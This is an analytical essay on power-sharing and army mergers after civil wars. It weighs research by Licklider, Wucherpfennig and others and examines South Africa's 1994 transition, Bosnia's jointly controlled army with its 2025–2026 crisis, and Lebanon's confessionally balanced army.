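Sustainable Security's article also lists five ways a merger might prevent war. It might make the former enemies safer and employ fighters who might otherwise return to war. It might also show that leaders on both sides are sincere, because they are taking a serious risk, or give the country a symbol of unity. Finally, negotiating the merger might build trust that helps with other disputes.

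Licklider asked the experts who had studied each country whether they had seen any of these effects. A few said yes, but only for the symbolic effect, which he notes may be the hardest to observe. In *United They Fall*, Krebs and Licklider (2016) use the same cases to reject most of these explanations.

Asking experts what they noticed is a weak test, because they would not notice an attack that a merger had prevented. All eleven countries had some kind of merger, so the study cannot show what would have happened without one. The peace ratings are also disputable. Krebs and Licklider describe the Democratic Republic of Congo as having something close to durable peace, while Johnson lists its 2003 settlement among the failures. Changing that one country's rating would weaken the link between deeper mergers and peace.

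### Coups after peace agreements

Most of this research is about whether civil war returns, but a merged army can also fail as a system of shared control if some of its officers seize the government. White (2020), in *The Perils of Peace*, argues that peace agreements after civil wars make military coups more likely. Civil War Paths' *Power-sharing and the risks of coups in post-conflict settings* cites White's finding that the risk of a coup doubles in the year after the parties sign an agreement.

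Leaders also face a high risk of coups before the war ends. *Leader culpability and coups during civil war* (Sudduth 2020) cites earlier research that found coup attempts were about 82 percent more likely during a civil war than in peacetime. Nearly one in four coup attempts since 1950 took place during a civil war. Some of the danger after an agreement may therefore carry over from the war.

Merging armies can give officers a reason to resist peace, because former enemies will compete with them for posts. Nepal's 2006 agreement provided for Maoist rebels to join the army, but the army chief announced that he would refuse them. When that failed, the military tried to recruit more non-Maoists to offset the rebels' arrival. In Sierra Leone, soldiers staged a coup in 1997 that derailed talks between the government and the Revolutionary United Front.

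White's result concerns peace agreements in general, so it does not show that merging armies doubles the risk of a coup. The Sierra Leone coup took place during negotiations, before any merger. Krebs and Licklider argue that when outsiders help build a strong merged army in a country with weak civilian institutions, its generals may start to interfere in politics or begin wars abroad. Licklider gives Rwanda as an example of a strong security force that led to military domination and less democracy.

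Statistics on renewed war can miss power-sharing arrangements that collapse without much bloodshed. Wucherpfennig, for example, counts a coup as conflict only if it causes enough deaths, so a year with a bloodless coup against a power-sharing government still counts as a year of peace. If one side took over a shared army without a fight, the arrangement would look successful. This matters for the comparison with AI because a party that gained sole control of a decisive system might not need to fight.

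### Whether power-sharing causes the peace

Even a strong link between power-sharing and peace could be misleading, because governments choose when to share power. If they mainly share it where peace is already likely, the studies overstate its effect. This could happen if enemies who already have some trust in each other find it easier to agree, or if governments keep their most dangerous rivals out for fear of a coup. If governments instead share power mainly with groups that would otherwise rebel, the studies understate its effect, because those groups were more likely to fight to begin with.

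Wucherpfennig uses a simple model to show that both can happen. A government decides whether to exclude a rival group or give it a fixed share of power, and the group then decides whether to fight. Suppose total control is worth 100, and each side loses 10 by fighting. The government can offer the group 40, but weak institutions make the promise only half credible, so the offer is worth 20 to the group.

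A group with less than a 10 percent chance of winning won't fight even if it is excluded, because its expected gain is smaller than the cost of fighting. The government therefore excludes it and keeps everything. A group with a 25 percent chance would expect 25 − 10 = 15 from fighting, so it would fight if excluded but prefers the government's offer to share power. The government would expect 75 − 10 = 65 from a war with this group but keeps 80 if it shares power, so it makes the offer and both sides stay at peace.

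A group with a 40 percent chance of winning expects 30 from fighting, so it would reject an offer worth 20. Since the group will fight either way, the government has no reason to share power. If institutions made the government's promise fully credible, the offer would be worth 40 and the group would accept it. The government would then keep 60, compared with 50 from a war. In this model, governments share power with groups that are dangerous enough to make sharing necessary but not so strong that they would reject the offer. Better institutions allow governments to reach deals with stronger groups.

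Wucherpfennig then estimated the government's choice and the group's response together, using data on 853 politically relevant ethnic groups from 1946 to 2017. The data contain 29,734 yearly observations of a group and its government. Groups shared executive power in 10,644 of these. Across all the observations, 221 new conflicts began, fewer than one per 100 observations. The method allows for unmeasured factors, such as a group's access to weapons, that might affect both whether the group receives a share of power and whether it fights.

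After this correction, power-sharing still reduced the chance of conflict. Analyzing the same data without the correction understated the benefit by almost 20 percent, which suggests that governments tend to share power with the more dangerous groups. The benefit also appeared among groups that had fought before. The overall result was similar when Wucherpfennig counted only conflicts over the central government.

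The correction's reliability depends on the model behind it. Wucherpfennig measures a group's strength by its share of the population, which is a poor guide to its weapons or organisation, and uses the same figure for its share of power. The model includes only one challenger, though many governments face several. The data also cover ethnic groups that share executive office, including groups that have never been at war, so they are stronger evidence for political inclusion in general than for merging two hostile armies.

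Researchers usually try to solve this kind of problem with an instrument, a factor that makes power-sharing more likely and affects war only in that way. An earlier study by Wucherpfennig and two colleagues used differences between French and British colonial rule to explain which groups held power at independence. It covered only 167 ethnic groups, and colonial rule may have affected later wars in other ways. Sambanis concludes that the cross-national research has no valid instrument, so unknown bias could affect any published correlation.

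Johnson checked whether features of a conflict, such as its length or the strength of the rebels, predicted which settlements would share power, and found no clear pattern. This makes it less likely that the results arose because power-sharing was used mostly after wars that were easier to settle, but it cannot rule out causes that are hard to measure, such as trust between leaders.

Krebs and Licklider argue that politics drives both military integration and peace. In their account, leaders are willing to merge their forces when they have compatible aims and expect the settlement to last. Leaders who distrust each other keep troops in reserve, and the same distrust leads them back to war. If so, pressing the parties to merge would not remove the distrust that causes both the merger and the peace to fail. Krebs and Licklider therefore advise outsiders not to promote mergers, though Licklider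 accepts that outsiders can help when local leaders want one.

This argument doesn't contradict Wucherpfennig's findings, because a share in government may prevent war even if mixing soldiers does not. It is harder to reconcile with Johnson's results on command. Krebs and Licklider could reply that only leaders who already trust each other agree to share command, and Johnson's data don't rule that out. But a government may also share command because it has no other way to persuade armed rebels to give up their troops. In that case, sharing command would help create the political conditions that Krebs and Licklider treat as its cause.

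Mergers that outsiders pushed reluctant parties into should help separate the two explanations, because they depended less on local goodwill. Bosnia is close to such a case. Its army still organises units by nationality and has little political importance, yet the country has remained at peace. This suggests that peace can last without a deep merger, but the foreign supervision that produced the merger may be what kept the peace.

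## South Africa: a temporary share of power and one merged army

South Africa's parties designed their own army merger, with far less foreign supervision than Bosnia had. The National Party had ruled since 1948 through apartheid, a system of racial separation that denied the black majority the vote. Its main opponent, the African National Congress (ANC), had fought it from exile and underground. Talks began in 1990 and led to the first election open to all races, in April 1994. The National Party expected to lose that election but controlled by far the strongest army in the country, so the settlement needed terms under which it would agree to hand that army over.

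### Guaranteed cabinet seats for five years

South Africa's interim constitution, the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, Act 200 of 1993*, set up a government of national unity. Any party with at least 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could name a deputy president for a five-year term, and any party with at least 20 could claim cabinet posts in proportion to its seats.

Three parties qualified for ministries. According to Mashike, in *The Formation of the South African National Defence Force*, the ANC won 252 seats, the National Party 82, and the Inkatha Freedom Party, a mainly Zulu party, 43. The National Party had just over the 80 seats that entitled a party to name a deputy president. It could have named one even with fewer than 80, because the second-largest party had that right if fewer than two parties reached 80. The constitution set the number of seats needed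 for each ministry by dividing the three parties' 377 seats by the number of ministerial posts plus one. With the maximum of 27 ministers, a party received one post for every 13.46 seats, which gave the ANC 18 ministers, the National Party six and Inkatha three.

These posts let their holders take part in decisions but not block them. The constitution required the parties to seek consensus on who got which ministry, but if they failed, the president decided. Each party leader chose only which of the party's members would fill its posts. The president needed the cabinet's agreement to use many of his other powers, but the cabinet followed its own decision-making procedures, and two-thirds of its ministers came from the ANC.

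The constitution also provided that if a party refused to take part, the remaining parties would divide the posts among themselves, and if all the others refused, the president could appoint anyone. On 9 May 1996, one day after parliament adopted a permanent constitution, F. W. de Klerk, the last white president and by then a deputy president, announced that the National Party would leave the government. The party gave up nearly three years of guaranteed office. In the text reproduced by ICT Policy Africa, the permanent constitution kept the 20-seat rule and let deputy presidents serve until 30 April 1999. The government continued with Inkatha as a junior partner, according to the online reference article *Cabinet of Nelson Mandela*.

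### Seven forces in one army

The interim constitution made the new South African National Defence Force (SANDF) the country's only army, so no party could lawfully keep forces of its own. Seven forces merged into it. The largest was the South African Defence Force (SADF), the white government's army. Four came from Transkei, Venda, Bophuthatswana and Ciskei, the "homelands" that the apartheid government had set apart for black South Africans and declared independent. The other two were guerrilla armies: Umkhonto we Sizwe (MK), the ANC's armed wing, and the Azanian People's Liberation Army (APLA), which belonged to the smaller Pan Africanist Congress. Licklider counts eight, perhaps because some 2,000 members of an Inkatha-linked force from KwaZulu joined later as new recruits at the lowest rank.

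Both main parties kept their armies until late in the talks. Williams (1995), in *South Africa's New Defense Force*, dates direct negotiations between the two armies to November 1993, more than three years after the political talks began, and explains that each side wanted to keep a force in case the talks failed. There had been earlier contacts, however. Peace Accords Matrix, a University of Notre Dame project that tracks how parties carry out peace agreements, records a deal on the principles of integration in April 1993.

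A joint planning council designed the new army between January and April 1994. SADF officers dominated the work because almost nobody else knew how to plan a large conventional force. MK still had what Williams calls a de facto veto, since the council could not reach agreement without MK. The army the council designed looked much like the SADF, with nearly the same headquarters, staff structure and training colleges.

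Each force submitted a list of its members, and anyone on a list could join. Mashike gives these totals:

| Force | Names on first lists | Names added by October 1996 | Share of final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADF | 82,705 | none | 61% |
| Four homeland armies | 11,039 | none | 8% |
| MK | 27,801 | 4,355 | 24% |
| APLA | 6,000 | 3,864 | 7% |

The guerrilla lists probably overstate the size of the guerrilla armies. A 1991 estimate put MK at about 10,000 people, and its list later included members of township self-defence units. Critics accused the liberation armies of padding their lists to gain bargaining power. An SADF general named Reich toured the country checking applicants, sometimes by asking them to draw the camp where they said they had trained. His committee included members of MK and APLA, but Mashike sees Reich's power to add and remove names as a sign that the old army was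 deciding who counted as a guerrilla.

According to Peace Accords Matrix's *Military Reform*, about 10,500 former guerrillas had joined the new army by June 1995. That was only a quarter of the roughly 42,000 names that MK and APLA eventually submitted.

The SANDF's first commander was Georg Meiring, the last chief of the SADF. Within two months the SANDF had appointed nine former guerrillas as generals, including the chief of staff, who was in effect second in command. One of the nine, Siphiwe Nyanda of MK, replaced Meiring in 1998, after Meiring had given President Nelson Mandela a report of a coup plot and an inquiry had dismissed it.

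### Ranks, walkouts and the British advisers

Former SADF soldiers kept their ranks and posts. Officials only checked their files and sent them letters of appointment. Andrew Masondo, an MK general who helped run the merger, told Mashike that the check was an afterthought, added because some SADF members behaved as if they were absorbing the other forces.

Guerrillas had to report to assembly camps and prove what rank they deserved. A placement board with members from the different forces weighed their schooling, age, experience and test results. On one aptitude test, scored from one to nine, a six marked a candidate as a potential officer, and anyone who scored below three could not join. Those who passed then took "bridging" courses under SADF instructors to qualify for the rank the board had given them.

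The boards usually placed MK members one or two ranks below the rank they claimed. The ANC had ranked an officer named Mbatha as a lieutenant colonel, but the board made him a major because of his age. He was 26, and the board told him that SADF majors were all at least 35. He recalled that candidates eventually learned to claim two ranks above the one they wanted.

The SADF could supply only 2,000 of the estimated 16,000 beds the camps needed, and people waited there for months with nothing to do. In late 1994 most of the roughly 6,800 MK members in the camps walked out over living conditions, unpaid salaries, delays and racism from white officers. Mandela treated them leniently, and most came back within two weeks. About a week later more than 2,200 walked out again. This time he told them to leave the army or return within two weeks and face a court-martial, and most returned. Williams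 thinks this decision won Mandela the respect of the old army's generals.

Britain played a small part in the merger. The Independent's *British officers prepare to unite rival SA armies* reported a team of 31 officers, due to stay for two to five years. The team still had 16 members when a minister described its work in Hansard (2000). The officers checked training standards, monitored selection and ruled on disputes between the forces over training, promotion and evaluation. For example, when MK's rankings clashed with SADF criteria, they suggested that a committee assess candidates before the placement board saw them.

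The advisers could also complain in public. South African History Online recounts that they once accused the SANDF's commanders of delaying the integration of former guerrillas, and that their correspondence with the army chief went before parliament's defence committee. Some former guerrillas, including an APLA colonel named Sigela who spoke to Mashike, still thought the team protected the SADF. A writer whom Mashike cites credits the team with much of the merger's credibility. The team was not a guarantor in Walter's sense, because its 31 officers could not have punished either side for breaking the agreement.

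Mashike concludes that the SADF absorbed the other forces. SADF members kept their old service numbers, while everyone else received numbers beginning with 94 or 96. A commander could therefore tell from the number where a soldier came from. Williams agrees that the SADF absorbed most newcomers but thinks real integration happened at the top, where MK generals held some of the most influential posts. Tension lasted for years in the lower ranks, and in 1999 a black officer killed seven white officers and a white civilian.

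### What the losing side kept

The interim constitution protected the people who ran the old state for longer than it protected their party's place in government. Soldiers and civil servants kept their jobs, and their pensionable salaries could not fall below the existing level. Politicians kept their pension rights. To stop officials from rewarding themselves during the transition, a commission led by a judge could reverse improper promotions and contracts made between April 1993 and September 1994. Guerrillas had a weaker claim because each still had to agree terms of appointment with the new army.

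The ANC also accepted an amnesty, which Mashike attributes to fear of a civil war or a coup by the security forces. People who had committed political crimes could escape prosecution and civil lawsuits if they fully disclosed their crimes and showed that they had acted for a recognised political authority. Few SADF members used this offer. They insisted on a group submission, and Mashike names only one exception.

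They ran little risk by refusing. Prosecutors did try Wouter Basson, who had led the apartheid government's secret chemical and biological weapons programme, but the court acquitted him on every charge. In 2000 the Pan Africanist Congress was still campaigning for the release of 408 former APLA fighters, most of whom had unsuccessfully applied for amnesty.

Under an ANC victory in 1994, a white colonel would serve a new president but keep his rank, salary and pension, and he would have a way to avoid prison if he had committed crimes under orders. In Fearon and Laitin's model, enemies are more willing to try sharing power when they have less to lose from defeat. In South Africa, these protections also went to the people best able to stop the transition by force.

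With its large majority, the ANC might have broken these promises once it was in office, but it needed the SADF's staff to run the army. MK had wanted to manage the assembly camps itself but gave up the idea because it lacked the capacity. Masondo defended building on the SADF partly because the country was too violent in 1994 to go without a working army, and partly because soldiers who kept their jobs were less likely to join groups that wanted to wreck the transition.

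The guarantees made it harder to shrink the army. According to Peace Accords Matrix, the planners meant to cut it from at least 120,000 people to about 90,000 in three years, and budget cuts soon made even 90,000 unaffordable. The constitution made it hard to dismiss SADF members, and the ANC could hardly dismiss its own fighters because they already held too few senior posts. Williams expected the job cuts to cause more political trouble than the merger itself.

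### Shared control or an orderly transfer

South Africa had shared control for a short time around the election. In the months before the vote, a multi-party Transitional Executive Council oversaw the armed forces while the two armies planned their merger. In the days before the new president took office, the interim constitution barred the outgoing government from using its executive powers against the council's wishes. Once officials had certified the election result, De Klerk also needed the agreement of the winning party's leader. During those few days, neither side could lawfully direct the state without the other.

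This ended when Mandela became president on 10 May 1994. He was now commander-in-chief, and he appointed the head of the army. Parliament could vote to end a military deployment, but the ANC held 63 percent of the seats in the National Assembly.

When the National Party left two years later, the government carried on and no part of the army left with the party. If the party's share of power had been keeping the peace, one would expect its exit to have caused a crisis. This is rough evidence that South Africa's settlement was an orderly transfer of power to a side with a secure majority. The ANC went on to win a majority at every national election until 2024.

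The unity government may still have mattered before 1996. Adopting the permanent constitution required a two-thirds majority, which the ANC did not have, so other parties had some leverage over the text. The National Party left as soon as the constitution was finished. Its two years in government may also have reassured white officers and officials enough that they no longer needed the party in the cabinet. Nobody can know whether De Klerk's side would have accepted the election without a guaranteed place in the government that followed.

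Even so, the rivals did not run the army together for long, and the transfer explains more of what happened after May 1994 than joint control does.

South Africa is also weak evidence that temporary power-sharing is safe. Johnson found that it usually fails because rebels who disarm and then lose an election have no protection left. In South Africa the rebels won the election, and the temporary seats went to the old government, whose supporters had separate guarantees of their jobs and pensions. Another reason the merger was easier than most is that, as Williams points out, the SADF and MK had never fought a long war against each other. The SADF had fought mainly in Namibia and Angola, and MK had mostly clashed with the police.

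### Licklider's view of the merged army

Licklider, who wrote the South African chapter of his eleven-country study himself, counts the merger as a success. South Africans planned and controlled it, with useful help from outside. Like most of the merged armies he studied, the SANDF was less effective in battle than its predecessor but answered to civilians and committed fewer abuses. It never faced the test he considers hardest, whether a merged army will fight members of the groups it has taken in.

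He does not conclude that this merger, or any of the other ten, kept the peace. He thinks a merged army can contribute to peace but cannot replace a political settlement.

The order of events supports him. Most guerrillas entered the new army only after the election, so the merger itself cannot explain why the National Party agreed to the vote or accepted the result. The promise of a merger that left SADF officers in their posts may have helped. The old army's conduct during the election, when it was still under its own commanders, also helped. According to Williams, Mandela acknowledged that the vote could not have taken place without the military's support.

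## Bosnia: separate armies merged under foreign supervision

Bosnia's former enemies merged their armies ten years after their war ended, under pressure from foreign officials who also helped design the new force. The country's three main peoples, the mostly Muslim Bosniaks, the Orthodox Serbs and the Catholic Croats, had fought one another from 1992 to 1995. Bosnia's power-sharing guarantees have no end date, unlike South Africa's temporary guarantee of cabinet seats. Each of the three peoples can still stop the state from using its army.

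### What the Dayton agreement left in place

The Dayton agreement of 1995 kept Bosnia as one country but divided it into two largely self-governing entities. The Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina is mostly Bosniak and Croat, and Republika Srpska is the Serb entity, as Scoop's *Security Council Urged To Stand Firm* explains. Their boundaries broadly followed the front lines when the fighting stopped. Each entity kept its own army and defence ministry. The Federation's army had separate Bosniak and Croat components, so all three wartime forces survived in some form.

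The agreement gave the central state few powers and created many ways to veto its decisions. The presidency has one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb member, and the chair rotates among them every eight months. The upper house of parliament, the House of Peoples, has five delegates from each people and cannot meet unless at least three from each attend. Any three delegates from one people can therefore stop all legislation by staying away.

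Outsiders supervised both the soldiers and the politicians. NATO led the foreign troops until late 2004, when a European Union force, EUFOR, took over day-to-day security. Dayton also created a High Representative, a foreign official who oversees the civilian side of the agreement. In December 1997 the governments and organisations supervising the peace met in Bonn and backed the High Representative's authority to make binding decisions. Holders of the office have since used this authority to impose some laws and annul others. In Schmidt (2025), *Sixty-seventh report of the High Representative*, the German politician Christian Schmidt, who held the post from 2021 to 2026, describes himself as the final authority on interpreting the agreement's civilian terms. Republika Srpska's government rejects this claim and, in its own report to the UN Security Council (Republic of Srpska, 2026), accuses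 the office of illegally ruling by decree and centralising a federal country.

### How two armies became one

A merger looked unlikely until the Orao affair, a scandal over illegal arms sales to Iraq named after an aircraft firm in Republika Srpska. The sales suggested that the state could not control its own military institutions. According to NATO (2004), High Representative Paddy Ashdown responded in May 2003 by setting up the Defence Reform Commission. He asked it to draft the legal changes that would make Bosnia a credible candidate for the Partnership for Peace, NATO's programme for cooperation with non-members.

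The first reform created a defence ministry, a joint staff and an operational command for the whole country. But the entities kept most of the work of recruiting, training and supplying troops, and the state could only set standards for it. Balkan Diskurs' *Bosnia's Defense Reform* (2017) records resistance from officials in Republika Srpska, although both armies shrank considerably in 2004 and the new state posts were filled by ethnic quota. By the end of that year, state officials who tried to use even their limited authority met what the Defence Reform Commission's *AFBIH* (2005) calls "considerable institutional inertia". The commission also cites evidence that neither the state nor the entities fully controlled parts of the chain of command.

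A second source of pressure was NATO's condition that Bosnia cooperate with the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia before joining the Partnership for Peace. On 16 December 2004 NATO's secretary general wrote to the chairman of Bosnia's presidency that meeting this condition would require the state to take over the entities' remaining defence powers. Two weeks later Ashdown gave the commission a new mandate to transfer those powers to the state and close the entities' defence institutions. Ashdown had already decided that there should be one army, so the commission's task was to work out how to create it.

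Local politicians still took part. Bosnia's defence minister, Nikola Radovanović, co-chaired the commission with Raffi Gregorian of NATO's headquarters in Sarajevo, and the defence ministers of both entities were members. Local politicians' main incentive was NATO membership, which Bosnia had adopted as a national goal. The commission warned that NATO would never admit a country with "two armies and three ministries of defence". It also argued that Bosnia was wasting money on conscription and the reserves, which took nearly a fifth of the 2005 defence budget and produced soldiers with little training and no useful mission.

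Officials signed the draft laws in July 2005, and NATO (2005) welcomed this as progress towards the Partnership for Peace. Parliament passed the defence law on 5 October, according to Scoop's *Bosnia and Herzegovina*. Under the commission's timetable, the entities' defence ministries and commands would close on 1 January 2006, and the state would take over their staff and pay for all defence from a single budget. Conscription and a reserve of 60,000 people would end the same day. The new brigades had until July 2007 to form.

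### An army that three people must agree to use

The commission planned a professional force of 9,000 to 10,000. Orders pass from the presidency to the defence minister, then to the chief of the joint staff, and from there to two commands, one for operations and one for support. The three members of the presidency must agree before they can give an order.

The 2003 reform had divided the top three defence posts (minister, chief of staff and operational commander) among the three peoples, one each. A change of government could therefore force a reshuffle of generals. If a Croat replaced a Serb as minister, for example, a Croat general might have to give up his post to keep the balance. The 2005 plan gave the minister and each top commander two deputies from the other two peoples, so every senior office now includes all three, whoever heads it.

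Lower down, the army mixes its brigades but not its infantry battalions. There are three infantry regiments, one descended from each wartime army, and each regiment has three battalions. Each of the three main brigades takes one battalion from each regiment:

| Brigade headquarters | Bosniak lineage | Croat lineage | Serb lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banja Luka | 1 battalion | 1 battalion | 1 battalion |
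| Tuzla | 1 battalion | 1 battalion | 1 battalion |
| Mostar | 1 battalion | 1 battalion | 1 battalion |

The regiments have no power to give orders. They look after traditions and ceremonies, and their soldiers wear a regimental badge on one arm and the Bosnian flag on the other. But recruits may say which regiment they want, and the army may not assign them to one against their will, so soldiers can sort themselves by nationality. The commission defended the regiments as a source of morale and cohesion.

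This design leaves a split possible but awkward. A breakaway Serb force would have to pull one battalion out of each of three brigades. It would also lack artillery, engineers and signals units of its own, because those branches include members of all three peoples.

Krebs and Licklider judge the army small and politically irrelevant, and think its shallow integration reflects divisions that have outlasted the war. The consensus rule helps explain why the army is irrelevant. The Bosniak and Croat members of the presidency cannot send troops into Republika Srpska without the Serb member's consent, and the Serb member cannot use troops to support secession. This protects each people from the others, but it also prevents the state from using the army against a rebellion that one of the three members supports, which is probably the state's most serious internal threat.

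Bosnia therefore has shared control of its army in the strict sense, which South Africa had for only a few days in 1994. The army is unlikely ever to face Licklider's hardest test, which is fighting members of the groups it has taken in, because the members of the presidency would first have to agree to order it.

### What the vetoes cost

The House of Peoples shows how a veto can stall a legislature. Between October 2025 and April 2026 it completed only two sessions. Ten others never began or collapsed, according to the Office of the High Representative's *69th Report of the High Representative* (2026). Delegates from the main Serb party, the Alliance of Independent Social Democrats (SNSD), walked out of them, sometimes joined by delegates from the main Croat party.

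The lower house kept passing laws, but they could not take effect without the upper house's approval. The blocked laws included some that Bosnia must adopt before it can begin membership talks with the European Union. The walkouts also protected the SNSD, the party that organised them. The lower house had voted to remove two SNSD ministers, but the upper house could not confirm their removal without meeting.

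Bosniak politicians have also used this tactic. In March 2024 Bosniak delegates walked out of the House of Peoples over a Serb party's proposed law on the Constitutional Court, and the chamber did not resume normal work for more than seven months.

A party that could never get the presidency to disband the army can still weaken it by blocking agreement on its funding. In the past 25 years, politicians have adopted the state budget on time only five times, most recently for 2017. State institutions ran on temporary financing throughout 2025 and again from January 2026. Their budget has stayed at about the same level for more than a decade while the entities' budgets have grown, and the Office of the High Representative names defence and security among the areas worst affected.

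Schmidt's office argues that the system could work well enough if politicians wanted it to. This is probably true, but it is a weak defence, because vetoes exist to protect people who do not trust one another's intentions.

### The confrontation of 2025 and 2026

The most serious challenge to the state since Dayton began with the criminal trial of Milorad Dodik, the SNSD's leader and then president of Republika Srpska. Dodik had promoted a law under which the entity would ignore rulings of Bosnia's Constitutional Court, and he went ahead with it after Schmidt blocked it. On 26 February 2025 a state court sentenced him to a year in prison and barred him from office for six years.

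Republika Srpska's assembly responded the next day with laws banning the state's courts, prosecutors and police from operating in the entity. The Constitutional Court suspended these laws on 7 March, warning that they could set state and entity officials against each other and threaten the peace. Within a week the assembly adopted a draft constitution that described Republika Srpska as a sovereign state and gave it an army under its own president's command.

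The national army did not enforce the court's decisions. On 4 March the Bosniak and Croat members of the presidency, Denis Bećirović and Željko Komšić, asked for an urgent session on the crisis. The Serb member and chair, Željka Cvijanović, instead called a session on the budget, which failed for lack of a quorum. In April Bećirović and Komšić proposed asking EUFOR to help the police arrest Dodik. Cvijanović voted against the proposal and said she would invoke a clause that protects an entity's vital interests. She argued that the High Representative had provoked a political crisis and that there was no threat to security.

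Police normally arrest suspects, so the proposal does not prove that the army was useless. But it is telling that two members of the presidency sought help from foreign soldiers when their own state had several thousand. The last use of the army in Schmidt's account of the presidency's work was in December 2024, when all three members approved sending troops to help civilians and clear snow.

Civilian institutions eventually removed Dodik from office. An appeals panel upheld his sentence in mid-2025, and the election commission ended his term in August. On 18 October the assembly repealed the laws that had challenged the state and appointed an acting president. Dodik had also sought better relations with Washington, and Deutschlandfunk's *Nationalistische Parteien bei Wahlen in Bosnien-Herzegowina vorne* (2026) notes that the United States lifted its sanctions on him in 2025. It is hard to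 tell how much the courts, American diplomacy and the presence of EUFOR each contributed to the retreat.

Dodik kept control of his party, and his ally Siniša Karan won the election to succeed him. In March 2026 the Constitutional Court struck down the decision to adopt the draft constitution, which included a plan for a separate army. Dodik's party still did well in the general election of 4 October. With nearly all polling stations counted, Cvijanović had 55 percent of the vote for the Serb seat in the presidency, according to *Nationalisten führen bei Wahlen in Bosnien-Herzegowina* in News.

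The High Representative's position had meanwhile weakened. Schmidt announced in May 2026 that he would step down. *ООН удължи мандата на ЕУФОР в Босна и Херцеговина*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, attributes his resignation to pressure from the Trump administration. Louis Crishock, an American diplomat, became acting High Representative. At the end of October his office reported to the Security Council that direct attacks on the constitutional order had eased since early 2025, but that continuing obstruction and attempts to build parallel institutions were moving Republika Srpska towards separation in practice. At the same meeting the Council voted unanimously to keep EUFOR in Bosnia for another year.

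### Shared control or a foreign guarantor

The merged army cannot explain the first ten years of peace, because it did not yet exist. Both entities had armies that could have gone back to war, and foreign troops stood between them. This fits Walter's argument that a settlement needs an outside power able to punish either side. The Defence Reform Commission's account supports another explanation. Elected governments that wanted good relations with Bosnia had replaced autocratic ones in neighbouring countries, so Serb and Croat forces could no longer count on the neighbours that had backed them during the war.

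The commission expected the merger to make foreign enforcement unnecessary, but two decades later EUFOR is still in Bosnia. In September 2026 NATO and the European Union promised not to allow a "security vacuum" there, The Brussels Times reported in *NATO and EU vow to prevent security vacuum in Bosnia and Herzegovina*. Bosnia's partners evidently do not trust the shared army to keep the peace alone.

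Merging the armies may still have made the 2025 crisis less dangerous. When Republika Srpska's assembly banned the state's police, the entity had no army to enforce the ban, though its leaders included one in a draft constitution. It had its own police, but a clash between two police forces would have been easier to contain than one between two armies. If so, the merger helped by abolishing the separate armies and their commands, and it would have helped in much the same way even if nobody had been able to use the new army.

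EUFOR's contribution is harder to judge. It did not have to fight in 2025, which could mean that it deterred violence or that nobody intended any. Foreign threats of punishment short of force have looked weak. The European Union has had a legal framework for sanctions over Bosnia since 2011, but nobody was on its sanctions list in March 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU prolongs Bosnia sanctions framework amid risks to sovereignty, peace pact*.

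On balance, the evidence suggests that the guarantor explains the peace better than shared control does, mainly because foreign troops were present from the start and the joint army has stayed out of every serious dispute. The guarantor has also made vetoes less disruptive. Politicians can block a budget knowing that the state will not shut down, because in June 2022 Schmidt imposed a decision that provides temporary funding when parliament passes no budget. The shared army also depends on this funding.

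## Lebanon: a mixed army beside a militia that kept its weapons

Unlike Bosnia's army, Lebanon's mixes soldiers of different religions in every unit. But when the country rebuilt its army after the civil war of 1975 to 1990, the Shia Muslim movement Hezbollah kept its own fighters and weapons. The national army has stayed united since, largely because its commanders have refused to fight Hezbollah. They know the army split twice during the civil war, both times after a president used it against domestic opponents.

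### The splits of 1976 and 1984

Before the war, soldiers from every community served under a mostly Christian command. Florence Gaub's *Rebuilding Armed Forces* (2011), a comparison of the Lebanese and Iraqi armies, reports that Maronites, who belong to an Eastern Catholic church, made up 58 percent of officers in 1975. About 60 percent of ordinary soldiers were Shia. The army answered to its commander and the president, both Maronites by custom. The prime minister, by custom a Sunni Muslim, shared the blame for military operations but had little say over them.

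Lebanon's leaders disagreed most sharply about Palestinian guerrillas who used the country as a base against Israel. In April 1969 eleven people died when the security forces, including the army, clashed with demonstrators who supported the guerrillas, and the prime minister resigned. According to *Arming the State Against the Nation*, a Public Source essay that opposes using the army against Hezbollah, Sunni leaders then demanded a joint command drawn from several religious groups before they would agree to strengthen the army.

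The politicians were still deadlocked when the war began. President Suleiman Frangieh sent units, a few at a time, to support Christian militias against the Palestinians and the Lebanese left. According to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Lebanon's Army in Limbo*, only 5 percent of soldiers had deserted after eight months, compared with 24 percent of the police. In January 1976, a young Sunni lieutenant, Ahmad al-Khatib, led a mutiny, and about 3,000 soldiers joined his Lebanese Arab Army. They wanted to support the Palestinians and end the division of power by religion.

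The second split came after a large effort to rebuild the army. After Israel invaded in 1982, American instructors trained more than 10,000 men, about two-thirds of the combat troops, and the army was probably better prepared to fight than ever before. President Amine Gemayel sent it against Amal, a Shia militia, and the Progressive Socialist Party, which represented the Druze, a small religious community. In February 1984 Amal's leader, Nabih Berri, called on Shia soldiers to disobey orders to bombard districts of Beirut that Amal held. Many joined him, while Christian soldiers stationed in West Beirut crossed to East Beirut. Within weeks the army had broken up into regional brigades that largely ran themselves.

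Politics explains only some of these defections. One Shia soldier said his unit had orders to fire on the neighbourhood where he and his relatives lived. Many deserters disliked the militias too, but they could not shoot at their neighbours, or could not have gone home afterwards if they had. The army also split more easily because its brigades were organised along religious lines and could leave almost whole.

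In both crises the army's soldiers came from different communities, but those communities did not share command. The president could order the army to fight members of a community without that community's consent. A joint command might have prevented such an order, but it is less clear that it could have made the soldiers obey one.

### The Taif agreement and the rebuilt army

Lebanese members of parliament signed a settlement in October 1989 in the Saudi city of Taif. It kept the custom of a Maronite president, a Sunni prime minister and a Shia speaker of parliament, but moved executive power from the president to the cabinet as a whole and put the army under the cabinet's authority. The most serious decisions, including war and peace, now needed the support of two-thirds of the ministers. The settlement also divided seats in parliament and the cabinet equally between Christians and Muslims.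 Christians had previously held six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims.

The army applied a similar parity rule to its officers. Lebanon had introduced a quota in 1978 but enforced it strictly only after the war. Since then, half of each year's officer cadets have been Christian and half Muslim. Six officers from the main religious groups sit on a military council, which soon got the nickname "Confessional Council".

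Gaub compares distributing command posts to solving a Rubik's cube, because the army has to balance religious groups both across the whole force and up the chain of command. If a Sunni commands a company, for example, his deputy should be a Christian, perhaps Greek Orthodox. The brigade commander above them should be a Christian from another church, such as a Maronite.

The army also broke up the old brigades and mixed their soldiers, so no unit now belongs to one community. Gaub attributes much of the improvement in cohesion to training courses that explained the purpose of this mixing. She recommends that Iraq also move battalions between divisions, because politicians gain influence over units that stay in one area.

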